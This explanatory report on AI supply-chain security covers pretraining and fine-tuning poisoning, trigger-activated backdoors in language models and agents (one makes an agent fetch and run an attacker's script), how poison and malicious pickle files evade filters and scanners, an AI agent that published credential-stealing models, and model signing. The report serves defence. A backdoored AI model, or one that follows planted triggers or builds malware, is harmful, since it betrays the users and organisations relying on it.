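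The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smallest model, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The attacker probably also benefits because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them directly contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

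The pattern held for other behaviours. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and its success depended on the number of poisoned examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

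The threshold of 250 examples may not apply to every attack or model. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and a more complicated one may need more examples. The largest model tested was small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives *post-training*, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

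### From a comment box to a working backdoor

An attacker still has to get those documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a web page would get in. The researchers simulated the attack on saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. About 3.4 percent of the pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments they inserted, and 5.5 percent of those got through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of about 0.13 percent of pages on which a posted comment would reach the training data.

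At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to land 250 documents. Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comments, so an attacker who skips such pages would need only about 6,300 comments by the same figures, which is not many for automated posting software. The true number is probably higher, since the simulation left out websites' own spam protection, and private crawlers and filters may behave differently.

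In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models, using only clean data, to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it.

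One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could already exist on the target's machine, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant it. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command. The attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts with the largest model, 51.9 percent with the middle one and 13.1 percent with the smallest. When the trigger was an odd string of punctuation, the attack succeeded on only 10.5 percent of prompts with the largest model.

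The most effective poisoned documents didn't look much like an attack. They stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. Other documents showed fake conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the prose documents reached 92.7 percent and the conversations 3.2 percent.

However, the 0.1 percent dose came to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4 percent in a single training run. Hu and colleagues tried low doses only with the punctuation trigger, so it is still unknown how many documents the more dangerous file-path trigger needs.

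Poison that shifts a model's opinions seems to fade more. Graf and colleagues made models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a 0.1 percent dose raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. Opinion shifts may fade more because instruction training keeps changing how a model answers ordinary questions, but doesn't change its response to a trigger that the clean data doesn't contain.

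None of these teams pretrained a model larger than 13 billion parameters, so any claim about how vulnerable the biggest models are is an extrapolation. For fine-tuning, *SilentCall* (2026), which studied hidden tool use in open-weight agents, again found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

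### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Suppose the company's web data has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers check a random million. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − 0.00000025)^1,000,000, or about 22 percent. The other 78 percent of the time, even careful reviewers will find nothing because the sample contains no poisoned documents.

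Reviewers would need to check about 12 million documents for a 95 percent chance of finding a poisoned one. At ten seconds each, that would take over 33,000 hours, or roughly 18 years of one person's working time. They would also have to recognise the poison. Finding even one poisoned document would be valuable, though, because the company could then search all one billion documents for the same trigger or web address.

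An automatic filter can check every document, but it has to catch nearly all the poison. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and the filter removes 90 percent, the attacker can submit 2,500. The quality filters that developers already use aren't designed to catch poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5 percent of pages with poisoned comments survived, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with natural comments, so the filters removed most of the poison only because they remove most pages of any kind. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

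Filters do much worse against an attacker who designs the poison to evade them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to praise it. The remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion or a one-line definition of a technical term, looked harmless, but models fine-tuned on them still came to favour the target.

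The filters caught every sample of an older attack that used an odd trigger word, but less than 6 percent of the new poison, about the same rate at which they flagged clean data. Telling a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was hardly helped. When the researchers removed a random tenth of the data as a control, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in answer to 50 percent of questions about its favourite things. The figure was 56 percent after the fully informed filter and 44 percent after another model had rewritten every answer. None of eleven defences consistently stopped the attack, although a classifier trained on real samples of the poison blocked one of four targets.

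Most of these tests generously assumed that the attacker could poison the whole fine-tuning dataset. The attack's success also depended on the share of poisoned data, as 2,000 poisoned samples in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. A company could therefore weaken the attack by limiting how much fine-tuning data comes from any one supplier. That limit would do little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, which needed only 250 documents regardless of their share of the data.

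This difference affects the advice from the NSA and its partners to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, provided there are few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times more clean data made little difference in fine-tuning. Dilution might still help against Phantom Transfer.

The agencies also suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, but an attacker who can post thousands of comments may be able to fake such repetition for text. They call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it for now.

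### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

Ordinary tests are almost useless for detecting backdoors. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model, and never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks. To find a backdoor, a tester has to search for the trigger or for traces of it inside the model.

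Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), it first extracts text that the model has memorised, which may include pieces of the poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious strings and scores them, partly by how they change the model's outputs and its *attention*, the weight it gives to different parts of the input. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The scanner doesn't work on proprietary models, so a hospital that only rents a model can't use it.

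The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten would still raise no false alarms about a quarter of the time. The scanner was less dependable when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which varies from case to case. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six such models. An attacker who knew about the scanner would therefore avoid a fixed output.

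Other methods give less precise clues to a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a technique that ranked phrases about deployment first when tried on a model whose trigger was a deployment marker. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a place to start looking. *Probes*, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, have separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, though these were models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

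Questioning the model can also reveal poisoning. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models with a planted preference, an AI judge noticed something wrong in every case, but also in 30 percent of cases with a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a theoretical limit on how well an attacker can hide a backdoor. It considers backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the attacker pairs certain inputs with a bad response. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, then training has learned the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. So no trigger can be both plantable in this way and computationally impossible to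 reconstruct. However, the defender must first get those examples, and collecting hundreds of labelled triggers is most of the work of uncovering the backdoor.

This proof doesn't cover a dishonest trainer, who can do more than supply bad examples. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that such a trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of networks, and that these backdoors are statistically undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. A clean scan of a downloaded model therefore doesn't remove the need to trust its maker.

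A backdoor may get past every test, so it makes sense to limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolation with few permissions and requiring human approval for risky commands. An agent that cannot download and run a script cannot carry out their attack, whatever the trigger is.

### Removing a suspect source

If the company finds poison, it could continue training on clean data in the hope that the backdoor fades, but the one in the German example faded slowly and unevenly. Specialised removal methods have worked better in some tested models but may not do so in others. Retraining without the suspect source is more certain to remove the backdoor, if the company's records show everything that came from that source.

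The cost of retraining to remove poison depends on where it entered. The company can retrain a hospital's adapter fairly cheaply, while repeating all of pretraining could cost tens of millions of dollars. If the suspect source entered late, say 60 percent of the way through pretraining, the company can restart from a checkpoint just before that point and repeat only the last 40 percent. But developers usually shuffle web text, so the poison is likely to be spread across the whole run, and even an early checkpoint may have been trained on some of it. The company could avoid this by training on its least trusted sources last, although the model would then get less training on clean data afterwards to weaken any backdoor.

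## Hardening the pipeline that builds and ships models

Besides poisoning a model through training, a data file can attack the machine that opens it, because some file formats can run programs. Downloaded models and software libraries carry the same risk. An attacker who gets code running on one machine can use its permissions and network connections to reach others. The company therefore has to control which files and packages it opens, and limit what each machine can reach in case a malicious one gets through.

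### How opening a model can run a program

Most AI developers write in the programming language Python, which has a built-in format, called *pickle*, for saving objects. A model's pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the model, and Python carries them out in order as it loads the file. Most of the instructions create harmless objects, such as numbers or lists. Others import a function by name and call it with values from the file. An ordinary model's file might call a function that arranges a million numbers into a table, but an attacker's file can call one that passes commands to the operating system. Those commands run during loading, before anyone sends the model a prompt, with all the permissions of whoever opened the file.

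Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, but pickle remains popular because it can save almost any object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories (the folders that hold models' files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 9.3 percent. The two papers identified pickle files differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but newer publishers seem to use the format much less.

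One defence is a loader that calls only a short list of approved functions. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, has had such a loader on by default since version 2.6, but many harmless models need other functions. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 percent had at least one model the loader would reject. Some library authors respond by switching the loader off for their users. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which works out a separate list of approved functions for each library from its source code. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8 percent of the 252 harmless ones.

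The *safetensors* format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem. A safetensors file has a header with the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a correctly written loader has nothing to execute.

But a model also needs a program to use its weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that a weights-only format just shifts the need for trust to that program. For common designs, the program is part of a standard library. For unusual ones, the publisher supplies Python files with the weights, and Hugging Face's libraries have a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that is supposed to stop those files from running unless the user agrees.

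Researchers bypassed that setting at least twice in 2026. In *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, Underhill (2026) reported a flaw in the Transformers library that let a model run code even with the setting off. In July, Zaban and Shani (2026) described similar flaws in diffusers, a library that users install about 200,000 times a day. The company should keep the setting off and the libraries up to date, but neither step guarantees protection.

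Safetensors also doesn't protect against backdoors, since converting a model leaves its weights unchanged. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, where a script may still load it. If a model exists only as pickle, the company can open it once on a machine with no network connection, save the weights as safetensors, move only that file into the pipeline, and erase the machine.

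A model format made of plain data can still be unsafe. Keras and Skops, two Python libraries advertised as loading models safely, store whole models as structured text. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in them, each of which let a model run arbitrary code. The loaders looked up functions by names taken from the text, so in practice they behaved rather like pickle. The Keras developers fixed the flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered the "safe mode" in Keras reliable enough to be a security boundary.

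Datasets raise the same problem. Some contain pickle files, and others come with a loading script or a configuration file that the processing software evaluates. Plain tables of text and numbers are safer, and the company can refuse any dataset that needs its own code.

### What file scanners miss

A scanner inspects a model file before anyone loads it and flags suspicious function calls. Hugging Face scans uploaded files this way, partly with a program called PickleScan. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models:

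| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could read. This overstates PickleScan's performance, because the files it couldn't read included seven malicious ones. Those seven came from *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which found 22 routes by which popular frameworks load pickle and showed that existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. More than a year later, none of the three older scanners could read any of the seven files.

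False alarms matter too, because malicious models are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 models that the company downloads is malicious. PickleScan would raise about 287 false alarms for each real one. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, finding one bad file would take about 72 hours. DITTO would raise about seven false alarms for each real one. However, DITTO relies on a language model to judge whether a function call looks legitimate, and its accuracy depends on the model used. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes.

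A scanner may also finish without reaching a verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) built 135 labelled groups of test files and found that ModelScan reached a verdict on only 49.6 percent of them. Every verdict was correct, so a standard accuracy score would have been perfect, even though ModelScan left 48 of the 70 malicious groups undecided. Another scanner, ModelAudit, caught all 70 but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless groups. The company's intake program must treat "no verdict" as a rejection, because a program that only looks for warnings would let in a file that crashes the scanner.

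Scanners do worst against files made to evade them. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) created 3,000 such files in *ShadowPickle*, and PickleScan and ModelScan caught none. Fickling caught them all, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped 2,039, and nearly all the files it missed used one kind of attack, which also needs the victim to install an altered software package. ModelTracer caught 2,681 with no false alarms, but it runs the suspect file to watch what it does, so it has to be used somewhere safe. Pradhan and colleagues also got example files onto all four public sites they tried. Hugging Face's scanners missed one of the three kinds of attack completely, and the other three sites flagged nothing.

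It is hard to tell how many malicious models are on public sites. Digregorio and colleagues report that the security company Protect AI had flagged 51,700 models on Hugging Face as unsafe or suspicious by April 2025. They also cite a three-month monitoring effort that found 91 malicious models. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that every one was harmless, but their sample contained only popular repositories, where malicious files may be less common.

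Attackers can put malware in a model repository without touching the weights file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that had over 200,000 downloads when the company found it on 7 May. The malware, which stole information from Windows machines, was in a script that users had to run, so there were probably fewer infections than downloads. In November an AI agent published credential-stealing models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that one contained no weights and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the researchers who found them saw no sign of a real victim.

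Neither attack would work at a company that takes models only from a list of approved publishers, copies just the safetensors file and a reviewed configuration, and never runs scripts from the repository.

### Packages that turn malicious overnight

An AI project may depend on hundreds of software packages, most of them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site. An attacker who takes over a trusted package reaches everyone who installs the next version.

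This happened on 24 March 2026 to LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call models from many providers and so often handles their access keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that two malicious releases collected credentials from any machine that installed them. PyPI blocked them 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload, by which time they had more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or some 258,000 in that time, so around 46 percent of installs fetched a malicious release. Those users had not told the installer to use a fixed version, which is called *pinning*. Build servers reinstall packages many times a day, so the number of victims is much smaller than the number of downloads. SOCRadar, a security company, puts it at more than 2,500 organisations.

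Either of two controls would have protected most of them. A *lock file* lists the exact version and hash of every package, including the packages that other packages need, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. A lock file fails only if someone updates it while the bad version is available. A *cooldown* makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old, which is about 28 times as long as the LiteLLM releases were available.

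Even if everyone waits three days, discovering malware shouldn't depend entirely on victims, because PyPI works with researchers who routinely scan new packages. A more serious concern is that a cooldown also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises letting those through early.

Pinning a package's version number without its hash leaves a gap, because publishers can add files to an existing release. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing key could add a file to a PyPI release that was years old. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days and said it knew of no case of anyone abusing this, according to its announcement as quoted by Willison (2026).

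The attackers got LiteLLM's publishing key through another compromised tool. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when the attackers compromised Trivy, a program that developers use to look for security flaws. Many build servers fetch Trivy's plug-in by a *tag*, a label, such as a version number, that the plug-in's owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 75 of the 76 tags to malicious code, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. A build that named the plug-in by the hash of its code would have kept running the old code, provided the old plug-in didn't itself download the newest Trivy. On 27 March the same campaign reached telnyx, another Python package, whose malicious releases stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

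LiteLLM's maintainers could also have limited the damage from a stolen key by publishing with short-lived tokens instead of permanent keys, as PyPI recommends. Both projects have since switched to short-lived tokens, although malware running inside the release job could still use one immediately.

### Notebooks, trackers, registries and the rest

Researchers do much of their early work in *notebooks*, documents in which they write and run code a piece at a time. A notebook usually runs with the researcher's own permissions, and people paste access keys into it because that is the quickest way to get something working. The key stays in the saved file and in every copy. Notebooks should fetch keys from a secrets manager when they run, and should not be able to reach production systems. If a key ends up in a shared code repository, the company has to revoke it, because deleting the line leaves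 the key in the repository's history.

*Experiment trackers* record the settings and results of each training run. They often store checkpoints too, and a carelessly written program may log its passwords along with its settings, yet teams tend to treat trackers as harmless dashboards and leave them open to the whole internal network. The tracker should require a login and filter out secrets, and the checkpoints should be kept in the protected weight store. Trackers also bring in packages that nobody deliberately chose. Integrity360, a security company, notes that the popular tracker MLflow depends on LiteLLM, so a team could have installed the malicious release without having heard of LiteLLM.

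A *model registry* holds the model versions that are ready for use. Registries often let too many people upload models or replace existing versions, and a serving machine set to load the latest version will load whatever is there. The registry should accept uploads only from the build server, reject pickle files, and never let anyone overwrite a version. Serving machines should request a specific version by its hash, which also lets them check signatures before loading.

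Build servers are attractive targets because they run new code all day and hold the keys for publishing it. An outsider who proposes a change to a public project may be able to make its build server run that change. PyPI advises projects to avoid build triggers that outsiders can set off and to require human review before a release. It also makes sense to run each job on a fresh machine and give the keys only to the release job.

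The build server often packs a program and its libraries into a *container image*, so that the program runs the same way on every machine. A password included in an image and deleted in a later build step may still ship with it, because images keep their earlier layers. Passwords should reach the container only when it starts. The company also has to pin images by hash and, because their software becomes outdated, rebuild them regularly with reviewed updates. A finished image can offer some protection. LiteLLM's official image was not affected by the March incident, according to SOCRadar.

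Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, and a flaw in that core can let a program in one container take over the others. This is a particular concern on *GPU clusters*, the groups of machines with specialised chips that train models. Clusters are expensive, so companies tend to run many teams' jobs side by side, often with shared storage and one powerful account for the scheduler that starts the jobs. Each job should instead have its own identity and have access only to its own data. Jobs that handle frontier weights need separate machines, and only a few administrators should be able to reach the scheduler's controls.

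### One compromised dataset worker, two networks

Dataset processors open files from strangers, so they are the most exposed part of the pipeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July that entered through dataset processing and reached internal credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. Users who had recorded a downloaded model's hash before July could also compare it with the hash of the hosted copy. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and improved its alerting so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes.

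Suppose a worker at the hospital company opens a malicious file while cleaning web pages, and the attacker can now run any code on that machine. How far the attacker gets from there depends mostly on decisions the company made beforehand. In a *flat* network, every internal machine can connect to every other. A *segmented* network is divided into zones, and only connections on an approved list can cross between them.

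| What the attacker wants | Flat design | Segmented design |
|---|---|---|
| Web documents | All of them, to read or change | The 1,000 in the current batch |
| Patient letters | All of them | None, because separate workers clean the letters |
| Training snapshots | Can overwrite them | Can only submit output, which another program checks |
| Credentials | A permanent cloud key that the whole data team shares | A token for one input and one output folder, valid for 15 minutes |
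| Weights and model registry | Open to anyone with the shared key | No permission and no network route |
| Build server and GPU cluster | Reachable over the internal network | No network route |
| A way to send data out | Any internet address | None, because a separate program downloads the files without opening them |
| Time | Until somebody notices | Until the batch ends and the company erases the worker |

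The segmented design needs both the network rules and the narrow token. If the worker still had the shared key, the attacker might reach the weights through the cloud provider's storage service, which the worker has to contact to get its files.

Even the segmented worker can do damage, because it controls the output for 1,000 documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, and the attacker could put them under the names of reputable websites in the same batch. The company can prevent this by giving each worker documents from a single source. A malicious file can then corrupt only the output from its own source, which the company can drop. If starting a fresh worker takes two seconds, a million sources would need about 556 extra machine-hours, or less than six hours spread across 100 machines.

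The program that receives the workers' output must also treat that output as untrusted. It should accept only plain text up to a fixed size, because an attacker could use pickled output to take over the receiving machine. A worker might break out of its container, so the company should run each worker in its own virtual machine, on hardware that holds no other credentials and runs no training jobs.

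## Signing models and checking them before and after loading

Pinning a model by its hash works well inside one company, where the build server and the serving machines can share a list of approved hashes. A hospital that downloads the company's model also has to know that the list is genuine, so the company signs the list.

### Signing a folder of files

A large model is usually stored as a folder of files. Suppose the company's release has 30 weight files totalling 140 GB, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and a chat template (which puts the user's words into the format used in the model's training).

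The release program hashes each of the 33 files and writes their names and hashes into a list called a *manifest*. Each line is about 100 bytes, so the manifest takes up about 3.3 kB. The program signs the manifest with the company's private key, saves the signature as a separate file, and enters it in a public log. Before loading the model, a serving machine checks the signature, hashes the files it received, and compares those hashes with the ones in the manifest.

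A single signature over the whole list is safer than 33 separate ones. With separate signatures, an attacker could swap in last year's chat template, which the company also signed, and every file would still pass verification.

Suppose an attacker who controls the storage changes one byte of weight file 17, then tries to hide it. (The hashes are invented.)

| What the attacker does | What the serving machine finds |
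|---|---|
| Changes the byte | The file's hash begins 9c3fa2 in the manifest, but the machine computes e07b41 |
| Also corrects the manifest | All 33 hashes match, but the signature doesn't fit the new manifest |
| Also signs the new manifest with another key | The signature is valid but comes from the wrong signer |
| Deletes the signature | There is no signature to check |
| Puts back last year's model with its signature | Everything matches |

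A machine that loads models must check that each signature comes from the expected signer, because an attacker can produce a valid signature with their own key. It must also reject unsigned models. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes such a check for KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. The server would not start if the check failed for any reason, including a crash of the checking program. An attacker who controls the storage could therefore keep the service offline, but Kliukovkin considers that better than serving an unverified model.

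A *rollback*, which restores an old model, is useful to an attacker if the old version has a known weakness. Kliukovkin's proposal checks the model's name and, where available, its version, but leaves open how to ensure that the model is recent. A company that controls its own servers can instead name the exact manifest hash in each deployment order.

Hashing 140 GB adds almost no time if the machine does it during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests on one cloud machine, the download took 37 minutes, and hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 percent to that time. Hashing in a separate pass afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again.

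Another program with write access could then change the files on disk before the server program reads them. If only the server program restarts, KServe doesn't repeat the start-up steps, so the model would load again without a new check. Giving the server a read-only copy reduces this risk but doesn't stop other programs on the machine from changing the files.

Some publishers sign only the weights. An attacker can then edit the chat template, which affects every prompt, without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through files like the chat template. Signing the whole release and checking the signature at run time would block the attack, but this is rare on open model hubs.

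### Recording how a model was made

A signed manifest doesn't record how anyone made the files. Other standards cover that, and they can be used together.

| Standard | What it records | Who issues the record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) | The names and hashes of a release's files, under one signature | The publisher |
| Sigstore | Which account signed something, and when | Sigstore's certificate service and public log |
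| SLSA provenance | Which system built an artifact, from what inputs and with what settings | The build system |
| in-toto statement | Any claim about files identified by their hashes | Whoever makes the claim |
| AI bill of materials | The datasets, base models and software that went into a model | Usually the developer |

OMS comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the same steps as the example above. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, a certificate from their own organisation, or Sigstore.

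Sigstore removes the need to guard a permanent signing key. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and receives a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. The signing program uses the key once, records the signature in a public log called Rekor, and discards the key. The attackers who took over LiteLLM used a stolen publishing key. Sigstore leaves no lasting signing key to steal, but attackers could still sign as the company if they took over the right account.

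According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log lets a company notice when a rogue insider signs something, but only if somebody there looks for signatures the company didn't intend to make. A public log also reveals that a release exists, so a company that wants to keep a model secret can run its own Sigstore service or sign with an ordinary key.

SLSA stands for "Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts". Its provenance record names the builder, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything the build used, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains. The build levels describe how hard the record is to fake:

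- **Level 0:** there is no record.
- **Level 1:** a record exists, but it may be unsigned and easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- **Level 3:** the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own code.

If the hospital model had provenance at level 3, an engineer who edited the training script could not also forge the record of which script ran. But the record would not show that a dataset was poisoned, because it would list the correct hash whether the data was poisoned or clean. An outsider can often verify the record for an ordinary program by rebuilding the program and comparing the result. This is harder for a model, because repeating a large training run could cost millions of dollars and small differences in the order of calculations can change the weights.

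An in-toto statement is a common format for such claims. It contains the hashes of the files, the type of claim, and the details. The developer ralphbean notes in an issue filed with the model-signing project that model signatures, SLSA provenance and bills of materials can all take this form. The issue also raises the question of whether the model's signature should cover the hashes of the other records. If it doesn't, someone could remove a bill of materials without invalidating the signature.

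A bill of materials is most useful after something goes wrong, because the company can search its bills of materials for every model trained on a dataset that turns out to be poisoned. Sigstore's signing tool supports the two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. Signing a bill of materials doesn't make it complete, and publishers often leave out training datasets and base models. They declared training datasets for only 7.1 percent of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and a base model for 29.6 percent, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026).

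### Who signs models now

A few large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. Google's model hub Kaggle has tried a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF. Automatic signing is probably the most promising approach, since it requires no extra work from publishers.

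IBM signs its Granite models but still calls signing "an experimental feature". IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives separate instructions for checking versions up to 4.2, which use Sigstore, and versions from 5.0, which use certificates. A hospital that automated the older check would have to rewrite it when upgrading to 5.0 or later.

There seems to be no recent count of how many models on Hugging Face are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing there but predates OMS. A count of signatures also wouldn't measure how many users check them, which matters more.

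### A valid signature on a bad model

Suppose an outsider gets 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked in experiments by Souly and colleagues, into the company's web data. The company trains the model without noticing, and the release team signs it. Every hospital finds that the hashes match, the signature is valid, and the signer is the one it expected. The checks have all worked correctly, but every hospital now runs a model with a backdoor that only separate tests might reveal.

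The signature does help with the clean-up. Once the company learns of the backdoor, it can publish the hash of the bad manifest, and each hospital can tell whether it has that release.

Many people run a *quantized* copy of a model instead of the files that the developer signed. In a quantized copy, someone, often a stranger, has rounded the weights to perhaps four bits each. The developer's signature doesn't cover that copy. Whoever made it could add a backdoor and sign the result, and the new signature would be valid.

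One way to check the converter is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion reliably, partly because GGUF has no field for the converting machine's settings.

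The conversions were often repeatable once the missing details were known. In four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in the most common four-bit format from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details about how the converter ran, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly. Better record-keeping would therefore solve much of the problem, but repeating an honest conversion of backdoored weights would also reproduce the backdoor. A hospital that wants a smaller model could avoid relying on a stranger's conversion by checking the developer's signature, quantizing the weights itself, and signing the result.

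### Changing the weights after loading

Signature checks end once the files have passed, but the weights then stay in memory for days or weeks. *Rowhammer* can alter memory that an attacker has no permission to write to. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. If a program accesses some rows rapidly enough, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and may flip a bit there.

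*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of memory. The attacker had only an ordinary user's permissions and took turns using the card with the victim, as customers of some cloud services do. The researchers assumed that error correction, which can repair flipped bits, was off.

They first spent about 30 hours on each of four sections of memory and found eight bits that would flip. The attacker then released a piece of memory containing one of these bits. The card's memory manager gave that piece to the victim's program, which stored model weights in it. The attacker then hammered the nearby rows.

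The damage depended on which bit flipped. Each weight was a 16-bit number, and some of those bits set its scale. Changing the highest scale bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such number can swamp the rest of the calculation. The researchers tried 50 positions in each of five image-recognition models and reported the worst result:

| Model | Accuracy before | After flipping one vulnerable bit | After flipping a different one |
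|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
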